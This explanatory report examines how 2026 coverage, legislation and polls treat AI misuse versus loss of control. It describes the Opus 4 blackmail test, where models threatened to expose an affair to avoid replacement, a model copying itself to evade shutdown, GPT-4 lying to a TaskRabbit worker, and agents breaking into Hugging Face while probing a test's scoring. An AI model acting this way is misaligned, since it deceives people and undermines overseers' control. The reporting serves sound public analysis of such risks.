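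Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes suspected Russian spies who automated attacks on Ukrainian officials, extortionists who took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and a group in northern Yemen that used Claude models to write guidance software for rockets. People set the goals in all of these operations, although AI agents often did most of the work.

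Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September (Amodei, 2026). The essay lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as separate risks, but both of his reasons for slowing down concern control. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for that timeframe.

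Amodei was not asking companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, calls the company's unilateral measures modest. Puel also notes that in January Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

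Amodei explained that he had seen little point in the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two with current models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. Elon Musk backed the essay within hours.

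### How two stories became one

On 11 September, the day before the essay appeared, Gonzalez (2026) linked the report and the resignation in a single sentence of *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*. Gonzalez wrote that Anthropic's admission that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons, coming after a researcher had left over fears of losing control, had added to calls for Washington to halt AI's rapid advance. The report is about people deliberately misusing models, whereas Coxon resigned over fears that models would do things nobody wanted, but readers could easily conclude that both were evidence of the same danger.

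"Threat actors" is Anthropic's own phrase, and in the report's introduction the company applies it to biological misuse as well as other kinds. The chapter on biology is far more cautious. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and the company writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". One group sought a grant for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. Another scientist studied how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third project concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the last two, whose aims were largely medical, concerned venoms and toxins. Such research can lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons.

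The scientists, or the resellers who served them, had clearly evaded Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries. In the chikungunya case, the work was to take place at a military institute. But Anthropic hadn't shown that any of the five cases was misuse, because it didn't know what the scientists intended. It presented the cases as evidence that researchers with links to hostile states routinely get around its controls, and said they were not evidence that an attack was imminent.

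Only some of the press coverage kept this caution. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, and quotes its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the scientists as using the models "to develop biological weapons", as if their purpose were known.

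The report and the essay also call for different measures. Anthropic wants AI companies to check who their customers are, keep enough data to detect misuse, and reserve the most sensitive biological help for trusted users. None of this requires slower progress. The bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help, because filters kept the company's stronger models from doing that work, leaving only its weakest ones. This suggests that good safeguards can limit misuse while models improve. A slowdown would keep future models from giving such a researcher more help, but it wouldn't take away the models already in use.

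There was some reason to connect the two stories, since both mentioned bioweapons. WPLG quotes Coxon naming "extinction-level bioweapons" among the things AI might build. A model that can help a scientist make a virus more dangerous might also help a runaway system do so. But the biological cases contain no evidence that Claude would try any of this unprompted.

### Lawmakers answer Coxon

The first politicians to respond were reacting to Coxon. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), published on the morning of 10 September, describes statements lawmakers had already made that week about his concerns. The misuse report came out the same day, too late to explain the initial reaction. Their response was a change for Congress, where members had usually discussed misalignment in terms of China, terrorism or defective products.

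Reuters found that the response was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely take a forceful part in debates over AI. Democrats led the response, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. The Daily Wire cites a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives calling for regulation. The only Republicans in that count were Senator Ted Cruz and Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Anna Paulina Luna.

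Cruz, who had chaired the Senate's "Winning the AI Race" hearing in 2025, said on the television programme *The View* that he was working on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Like the extinction statement, that phrase does not specify how the harm would come about, so supporters who disagree about this can stay united only until the bill's terms have to be defined. Coxon gave the bill publicity but didn't inspire it. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

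Moran, a member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI". Luna asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to call a special session. In the remarks Reuters reported, neither said which danger Congress should address or what a law should require.

Several Democrats were more specific. Representative Ro Khanna wrote that the problem was "not just misuse, but lack of control", one of the few statements that week to name both. Most of his proposals concerned control. He wanted a federal agency to certify that developers can contain their models, with kill switches and a requirement for human permission before a system rewrites itself. He also wanted companies to be liable for AI agents on the open internet and to carry insurance. But he cited Hubinger's 10% without mentioning that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low.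 Representative Pramila Jayapal also left this out when she demanded that companies shut down "their dangerous models", although Coxon and Hubinger were mainly worried about models that don't exist yet.

Representative Ted Lieu promoted his AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Sanders justified the bill by saying that companies were losing control of their technology. White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* instead attributes it to concerns that AI could exploit weaknesses in organisations' systems and expose sensitive data. Human criminals could do the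 same, so readers could mistake a bill about runaway superintelligence for a cybersecurity measure.

### The sceptics' case

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the best-known rebuttal at a Politico conference on 16 September. He called the idea that AI would soon make humanity extinct a "hoax" that the media were spreading. Most people would have understood this as an attack on Coxon's fear of runaway AI. His claim does not affect the evidence that spies and extortionists use AI.

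"Hoax" is a poor description because it implies that people were spreading a story they knew to be false. The Daily Wire suspected Coxon of a publicity stunt but also mentioned reports that he would lose his Anthropic shares. Sacks has a stronger case if he means that nobody has shown how existing models could cause extinction. Hubinger's own assessment of those models supports that claim.

Sacks also argued that existing rules hold companies responsible for harmful tools. This argument covers both misuse and misalignment, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in was later an example of it. But as SB 1047's supporters had pointed out, lawsuits come after the harm is done, which is too late in a catastrophe.

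Vice President JD Vance didn't dismiss the danger of an uncontrollable AI. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, or else build defences against it. This makes the builder responsible, which is right if a company makes a misaligned system. But Coxon had described Anthropic's staff as locked in a race because they believed no one else would act responsibly. A company in that position may not stop unless its rivals do, and Vance also opposed a "one-world governance structure" that might coordinate them.

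The Daily Wire made a longer case against what it called "hysterics", part of which concerns motive. Coxon had been at Anthropic for five months at most, yet his resignation immediately received national coverage. Within 15 minutes of his post, officers of three advocacy groups had shared it, and all three groups had ties to funding from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon told Fox News that he hadn't coordinated with any third party. The shared funding is worth mentioning, but people who already campaign on a danger don't need to be told to repost a warning about it. Even if the announcement was coordinated, the warning could still be true.

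The other part is a demand for a mechanism, which is fair. Coxon pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, but hacking one website is far from killing everyone. The Daily Wire says that operators keep most critical infrastructure physically separate from the internet. If so, that helps against human hackers as well as rogue agents. It doesn't help against a pathogen, which Coxon also mentioned without explaining how an AI system would make or release one.

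The Daily Wire then argues that companies have no reason to wipe out their customers. This answers the charge that executives intend to kill people, but it doesn't address misalignment, where the executives don't want the result. The article later says that people who talk about AI killing us all generally mean that AI will also make "the bad guys" more productive, which is not what Coxon and Hubinger meant. A few paragraphs after that, it calls misalignment "the core risk" of AI and asks for controls, although it began by mocking the fear of runaway machines.

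A third group of sceptics thinks that warnings of danger help sell the product. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) treats the resignation, the misuse report and Amodei's essay as parts of one campaign, and jokes that Anthropic's marketing department "is called 'existential risk.'" Critics of the extinction statement had made the same complaint. It applies equally to warnings of misuse and of misalignment, and doesn't show that either kind is false.

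Trent's more specific charge is that slowing frontier AI would protect the companies already building it. Amodei partly invites this charge by promising that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The Daily Wire attributes the same motive to Anthropic, but says it wanted regulation because OpenAI had just overtaken it. The two accounts can't both be right about Anthropic's position, though a company might want protection whether it was ahead or behind. Neither explains why Coxon, two months before Anthropic sold shares, told the public that the company was acting irresponsibly.

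Other critics accepted that there were risks but objected to the remedy. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that China wouldn't stop just because the United States did, so the Sanders–Casar bill would give up the American lead without removing the danger. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to follow an American example. This is a serious argument against a pause in one country, but a much weaker one against kill switches, outside testing or checks on customers, which would reduce the American lead only slightly.

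### The Senate negotiations

By the following Monday, the alliance had to choose between remedies, and Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that there was "no consensus". OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the bipartisan talks in Cruz's Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. In the House, Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with the companies.

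Two days later, according to White, the draft Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating could require companies to get government approval before launching certain models. This seems to conflict with the earlier account of self-policing. The draft may have changed, or both accounts could be accurate if officials would approve a model based on its developer's own tests. Either way, OpenAI's support is striking, because Altman told Cruz's committee in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

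Approval before launch mainly addresses misuse by customers and would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be better placed to catch such a problem because they would watch training and internal use. They would do less to prevent criminal misuse unless they also examined how the company screens its customers.

In the House, Guthrie's committee was reviewing the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with particular attention to third-party testing. Casar wanted a new agency and a pause on "the most dangerous kind of research and development." Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for clear rules but did not back a particular bill.

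Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted lawmakers to settle who is accountable. He thought it "too easy" for a company to say that nobody is responsible because an agent did the bad thing. His proposal has an advantage over the others because it doesn't depend on which danger comes first. A company would have to answer for its agents whether a customer had misused them or they had ignored their instructions.

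Congress had still not settled on a law in November, when Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It distinguishes the causes of misuse and loss of control more clearly than his first essay does. Whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

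Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Risk assessments and audits can cover both misuse and misalignment. The speed limits are almost entirely about keeping control of AI, so someone who worries only about criminals has little reason to accept their drawbacks. Amodei still opposed a halt as infeasible and undesirable, which separates him from Sanders and Casar, and from Coxon, who was willing to consider a temporary ban.

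### The White House Accord and its auditors

The White House acted before Congress did. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Earlier that month, Trump had largely dismissed the warnings and insisted that the United States must not fall behind China.

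The Accord let Trump support safety measures without slowing anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the same occasion.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against "unintended system access" among the pact's terms. That phrase covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. It might also cover an outsider who gets into an AI company's own systems, depending on whose intentions count. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

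Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had been among the sceptics who feared that the Senate talks would let the industry regulate itself, but it signed an accord that relied on voluntary promises. The positions are compatible, since a company can accept a weak agreement while asking for a stronger law, and Amodei wrote in November that the Accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the agreement also gave politicians who didn't want a law an argument against one.

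The Accord's name also caused confusion, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, while Coxon, Hubinger and Sanders had been using "superintelligence" for a future system more capable than people. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the administration's term, but the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order didn't change the legal definition. If officials apply the word to ordinary chatbots, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound like a proposal to ban chatbots. A safety promise about "super intelligence" might also cover only existing products.

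The companies' promises got deadlines in December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Those standards will determine which danger the audits address. A report that a company had "passed" would mean little to the public without a list of what the auditor examined.

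### What "human control" promises

By November, politicians and executives who disagreed about almost everything else were endorsing "human control of AI". Few people object to the phrase, but human control does not protect against misuse, in which people already control the AI. The phrase reassures people about misalignment but leaves open which humans will be in control and what they will do.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human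 control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Bessent's version would forbid a machine to order an attack by itself, but it would let an officer approve hundreds of AI-selected targets in a few seconds each, with little control over any of the decisions. China's broader version also covers civilian systems, without indicating how anyone would check compliance. The dialogue and the AI incident reporting channel that the two governments announced in September may prove more useful, because an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers could look like an attack by a state.

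American companies argued about whether humans should voluntarily give up control to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

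Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said he wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

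| Who | What they promised or supported | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| China, on the Shenzhen talks | AI stays under human control | Whether a government may use it against its own people |
| Bessent, on the same talks | People take part in military decisions | How much time and information they have |
| Anthropic | Claude doesn't undermine oversight | Who does the overseeing |
| Amodei | AI stays subject to democratic processes | Which decisions voters may delegate |
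| Altman and Wang | Humans stay in charge | Which humans, and by what means |

Anthropic's reply about Claude therefore didn't quite answer the Axios report. The employees in the report were talking about people giving power to AI models, while training addresses the risk that a model will take power. Even if a model accepts every correction from its overseers, they can still decide to let it run a hospital or a ministry.

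People could lose control of AI by choosing to give it power. This wouldn't be misalignment, because they would intend the transfer, and it wouldn't be misuse unless somebody meant to cause harm by it. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't choose each turn but can tell the car to stop. But a society that had relied on AI for decades to run its courts, power grids and armed forces might keep the legal right to switch it off and have nobody who remembered how to do the work.

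## What news coverage says about the source of the danger

Between January 2022 and October 2024, journalists in six countries wrote about people misusing AI considerably more often than about AI systems failing or escaping control. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 English-language articles published in that period in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to find articles describing harm from AI and summarise each harm, whether actual or feared. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles.

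GPT-4o then assigned each impact to one of the seven broad categories in MIT's AI Risk Repository. The researchers labelled 300 impacts by hand to check the model's labels, which matched theirs closely, scoring 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

In the US sample, 31.1% of articles covered malicious actors and misuse, and about 20% covered AI system safety, failures and limitations. Misuse was ahead in all six countries. The gap was widest in Australia, at 38.7% to 14.4%, and narrowest in the United States. American outlets wrote most often about neither danger. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as lost jobs and growing inequality, appeared in 37.4% of their articles. (The figures add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several harms.)

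The system safety category includes misalignment, where AI pursues its own goals, but also dangerous capabilities, unreliable software, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI deserves rights. Allaham and colleagues published figures only for the broad categories, so the share of US articles about misalignment could be anywhere below 20%.

The choice of articles may also overrepresent misuse. The researchers searched for 40 terms, including "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", but not "superintelligence" or "alignment". The effect is probably small, since most articles about superintelligence also contain the search term "artificial intelligence". Paywalls and missing pages were a bigger problem, leaving the researchers with only 17.5% of the articles they tried to download.

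The same team reached a similar result with different categories. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) ranked six kinds of risk by how often they appeared in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

### What left and right meant by misuse

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 36.2% of those from left-biased outlets. Outlets closer to the centre covered it less.

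Judging by the numbers, both sides worried about criminals and terrorists, but most of the examples are about politics. Right-biased outlets accused the government of trying to "make AI woke" and objected that AI models recommended left-leaning news sources. Left-biased outlets feared that AI would promote a far-right agenda on social media and help conspiracy theorists spread false claims of voter fraud. Very few of their articles mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons, the example that senators and the supporters of SB 1047 used most.

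Officials who deliberately slant a model to influence voters are misusing it in the sense used here. But some of these complaints are about unplanned bias, such as a model favoring certain newspapers because of its training data, which is a fault in how the developer built it. The study counts both as misuse, so it makes the American press look more concerned with malicious people than it may have been.

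Coverage of system safety differed in the opposite way. Right-biased outlets wrote about AI wiping out humankind and people losing control of civilisation. Left-biased outlets wrote about weaknesses in existing products, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". That complaint is also partly about misuse, because someone has to break the guardrails.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Democrats led the response in Congress and the conservative Daily Wire mocked the alarm, so fear of runaway AI is not specific to the American right. Right-biased outlets also supplied only 5.8% of the US articles in the sample, or about 460, and a quarter of those came from NewsBusters, a site devoted to exposing what it considers liberal bias in the media. Its articles alone could explain many of the complaints about woke AI. Allaham and colleagues chose their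 quotations as illustrations and did not count how many misuse stories were about political bias.

### More danger, often with no stated cause

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers an earlier period and examines how journalists described danger, as well as how often. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

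The researchers used *frame semantics*, in which a word evokes a standard situation, or frame, with roles to fill. The word "warning", for example, evokes a frame with two roles, a speaker and a topic. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the use of the images is the topic. Software labelled the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out the frames connected with danger, such as risk, weapons, crime and catastrophe.

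After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The warning frame's share of all frames tripled. Ryazanov and colleagues also compared two risk frames. One requires the sentence to mention who or what is in danger, and its share rose by 39%. The other requires only a mention of danger, and its share rose by 87%. This was their first sign that journalists were increasingly calling AI risky without saying what it threatened.

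To check this, two coders separately read 200 sentences from each period, all of which contained a danger frame. They recorded whether AI was the source of the danger and, if so, the kind of danger.

| Number of sentences out of 200 | Before ChatGPT (coder 1, coder 2) | After ChatGPT (coder 1, coder 2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of danger | 70, 62 | 128, 135 |
| – unspecified or very broad danger | 26, 32 | 56, 61 |
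| – danger to humanity, such as extinction | 23, 21 | 33, 35 |
| – crime and cheating | 9, 4 | 17, 16 |
| – lost jobs | 6, 5 | 11, 16 |
| – specific reported cases | 6, 0 | 11, 7 |

Unspecified dangers rose from 13% to 28% of the sentences according to one coder, and from 16% to 30.5% according to the other. But sentences that presented AI as any kind of danger also roughly doubled. Among those sentences, the unspecified share rose from 37% to 44% for the first coder and fell from 52% to 45% for the second. Vague warnings became more common after ChatGPT mainly because warnings of all kinds did, and the study doesn't show that a typical warning became vaguer.

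Warnings were vague in both periods, however. After ChatGPT, about 70% of the sentences in which AI was the threat were about extinction or an unspecified danger, and even a sentence about extinction may leave out how it would happen. The coders had a category for crime but none for AI acting against its makers' wishes, so any such sentences must be in the other categories. They also judged each sentence separately, and a journalist may have explained the danger in the next one.

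Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused these changes. Their second period also includes the pause letter of March 2023 and ends the day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about extinction. Journalists who quoted either text would have repeated its wording, so some of the vagueness probably came from the campaigners. The share of articles mentioning AGI stayed at about 1.9%, which suggests the new alarm was not mainly about a future machine as capable as people.

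This also reveals a weakness in the larger study. GPT-4o had to give each impact a single label. It could choose "other", but a warning that AI might cause mass harm would fit several categories. The percentages for misuse and system safety may therefore include many statements with no specified cause.

Both studies are old. One covers news up to May 2023 and the other up to October 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before most people had heard of an AI agent doing such a thing. They also count what journalists published, which isn't evidence of what readers came to believe.

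### The blackmail test and its headlines

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail someone during a safety test. In the test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It had been instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

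A month later, Anthropic published a longer account covering 16 models from several companies. In the main version, a model named "Alex" had instructions to promote American interests, but its company's new leadership wanted a more global approach and planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. The researchers closed off the honest alternatives by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board couldn't be reached in time. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

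Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed someone in 96% of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Explicitly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its rate from 96% to 37%.

The results are evidence of misalignment. They show that models may behave this way when they have a goal, face a threat and have no acceptable way out. The results don't measure how often models would do it in an ordinary office, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real cases.

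Many people probably saw only the headlines. Readers could easily take the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* to describe something that happened to a customer. The article explains that the company was fictional and that the model had to choose between blackmail and replacement. It adds that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with managers by email. According to Anthropic, such extreme behaviour was "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The later figure of 96% is compatible with this because it comes from a scenario built to elicit the behaviour, but a reader who saw only the percentage would get a very different impression.

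Axios' headline *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) changed the finding more subtly, by presenting it as an ability. Any model that can write a threatening email has the ability to blackmail. The new finding was that a model chose to do it without anyone asking. The article itself makes this clear, describing a model that would act to preserve its own existence, as researchers had warned for years.

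Other outlets were more careful. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had only two real options. Fortune's (2025) story about the 16 models also covered an even more artificial scenario, in which most of the models tested let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and quoted Anthropic's description of the setup as "extremely contrived". *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), from the OECD's international monitor of AI harms, classified the coverage as a hazard rather than an incident because the harm was plausible but had not occurred.

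Later coverage sometimes dropped the caveats. A year later, *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (Siddell, 2026), a GB News story, blamed the model's behaviour on too much science fiction. The human user in the headline did not exist. The article does mention the fictional company, but it opens by presenting the threat as real. The science fiction claim is a loose version of Anthropic's own explanation, that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If Anthropic is right, this is an ordinary failure of training, but "turning evil" makes it sound as though the model had changed its character.

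Sometimes a journalist's source has already left out the context. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces an older story, told on television by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. GPT-4 told the worker that it had a vision impairment, a lie it came up with itself. But the transcripts show that researchers had instructed it to hire someone, supplied the TaskRabbit account and a false name, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. Harari's version closely followed OpenAI's report on the model, which had left out the researchers' instructions and help.

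### Whether such stories cost the field credibility

Some people who take existential risk seriously think that publicising such tests does more harm than good. They argue that a language model will reason its way through almost any scenario, and that if researchers give it conflicting aims and only one way to resolve them, it will often take that way. This shows that current training is fragile, but not that the model has lasting aims of its own, and an inconsistent model may be unable to carry out a long deception. When campaigners present the result as an early sign of a machine uprising, anyone who later reads about the setup has a reason to distrust the campaigners' better arguments too.

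Quanta goes further and calls such stories "marketing copy", a complaint that critics also made about the extinction statement. Its essay criticises Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton for telling an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to avoid being shut down. In the transcripts Quanta examined, researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had said that nothing else mattered. Hinton replied that he had relied on Anthropic's report about Claude 4, and that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that people don't behave this way, and that someone sent to fetch coffee, for example, doesn't first try to make sure nobody can stop them.

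The usual defense of contrived tests is that they raise awareness of a problem before it causes harm. In June 2025, Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong told Fortune (2025), "I don't think there's much awareness yet", and expected the issue to grow as AI agents became common. The same article criticized European law for dealing mainly with how people use AI rather than with models that misbehave. An article in Lawfare took the blackmail result as support for long-standing warnings about rogue AI, arguing that systems that get better at pursuing goals will by default consider every strategy that might work, including crime.

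Raising awareness is a good reason to publish the tests, but it doesn't justify leaving out how they worked. The BBC and Fortune explained in a few sentences that the company was fictional and the choice was forced, and the finding was still alarming. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that reading a set of three texts on AI's dangers, one of them about the blackmail test, made people less confident in safety testing.

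The events of July 2026 strengthened the case for taking such tests seriously. Three months earlier, Quanta's essay had concluded that there was no reason to fear AI tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown unless someone told it to. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face without being told to. But they were trying to learn how a test was scored, and nobody was threatening to switch them off. The break-in is therefore good evidence that models will do harmful things to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence that they have the will to survive described in so many headlines. Mitchell had allowed for harm of this kind in the same essay, saying that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

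## What surveys can and cannot show

American pollsters often ask whether people are worried about AI, but they seldom ask whether the worry is about people misusing AI or about AI itself. The most quoted results of 2026 come from questions about the speed of AI development. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, put a similar question to 2,140 adults, and the figure was 64% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

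A survey question about whether AI is moving too fast can't separate people's reasons for thinking so, which may include terrorists, escaping agents, a threatened job or a new data centre. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. His main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job, but he also brings up *The Terminator*, in which he says robots "came back and killed everybody".

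The two results also don't show whether the July break-ins and the September warnings changed anyone's mind. The figures, 63% and 64%, are nearly equal but hard to compare, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers (too fast, about right, too slow) account for nearly everyone. Among Pew respondents who had a view, three-quarters said "too quickly".

Questions about catastrophe have the same gap. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* describes a Monmouth University poll in which 55% thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat, up from 44% in 2015, but respondents didn't have to say how. A single word can narrow such a question. The AI Policy Institute, which both polls the public and campaigns for AI regulation, launched in August 2023 with a YouGov survey in which 83% of voters believed AI could "accidentally" cause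 a catastrophic event, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). "Accidentally" excludes terrorism but still covers everything from a faulty power-grid controller to a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Shortening the result to "83% fear an AI catastrophe" loses that exclusion.

### Polls that name the danger

A few surveys ask about particular dangers. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the organisation Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Clearer Thinking recruited them through its own online platform. *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the commercial pollster Civiqs, draws on 4,565 written answers to the question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" Civiqs names no outside client.

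Two more surveys come from campaigners. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the group's own poll. AP-NORC's September poll also had a question about human control.

| Poll | Who is behind it | People misusing AI | AI escaping human control |
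|---|---|---|---|
| Civiqs (4,565 answers, April to August 2025) | A commercial pollster | 14% mainly feared malicious use, and 8% deepfakes and impersonation | 8% mainly feared autonomous AI |
| Travis M. (403 people, October 2025) | Clearer Thinking | Scams ranked 2nd of 16 concerns, authoritarian control 3rd | Ceding control to AI ranked 7th, superintelligence 13th |
| Bryson Gillette (2,000 adults, September and October 2025) | The Future of Life Institute | 61% called military surveillance and automated weapons a good reason not to develop expert-level AI | 64% said the same of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways |
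| AI Policy Institute (1,007 likely voters, June 2026) | The institute itself | 78% chose standards against both bioweapons and loss of control over no regulation | 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch |
| Labow (2,140 adults, September 2026) | The Associated Press and NORC | No result reported | About 80% called human control a very or extremely important aim for the government |

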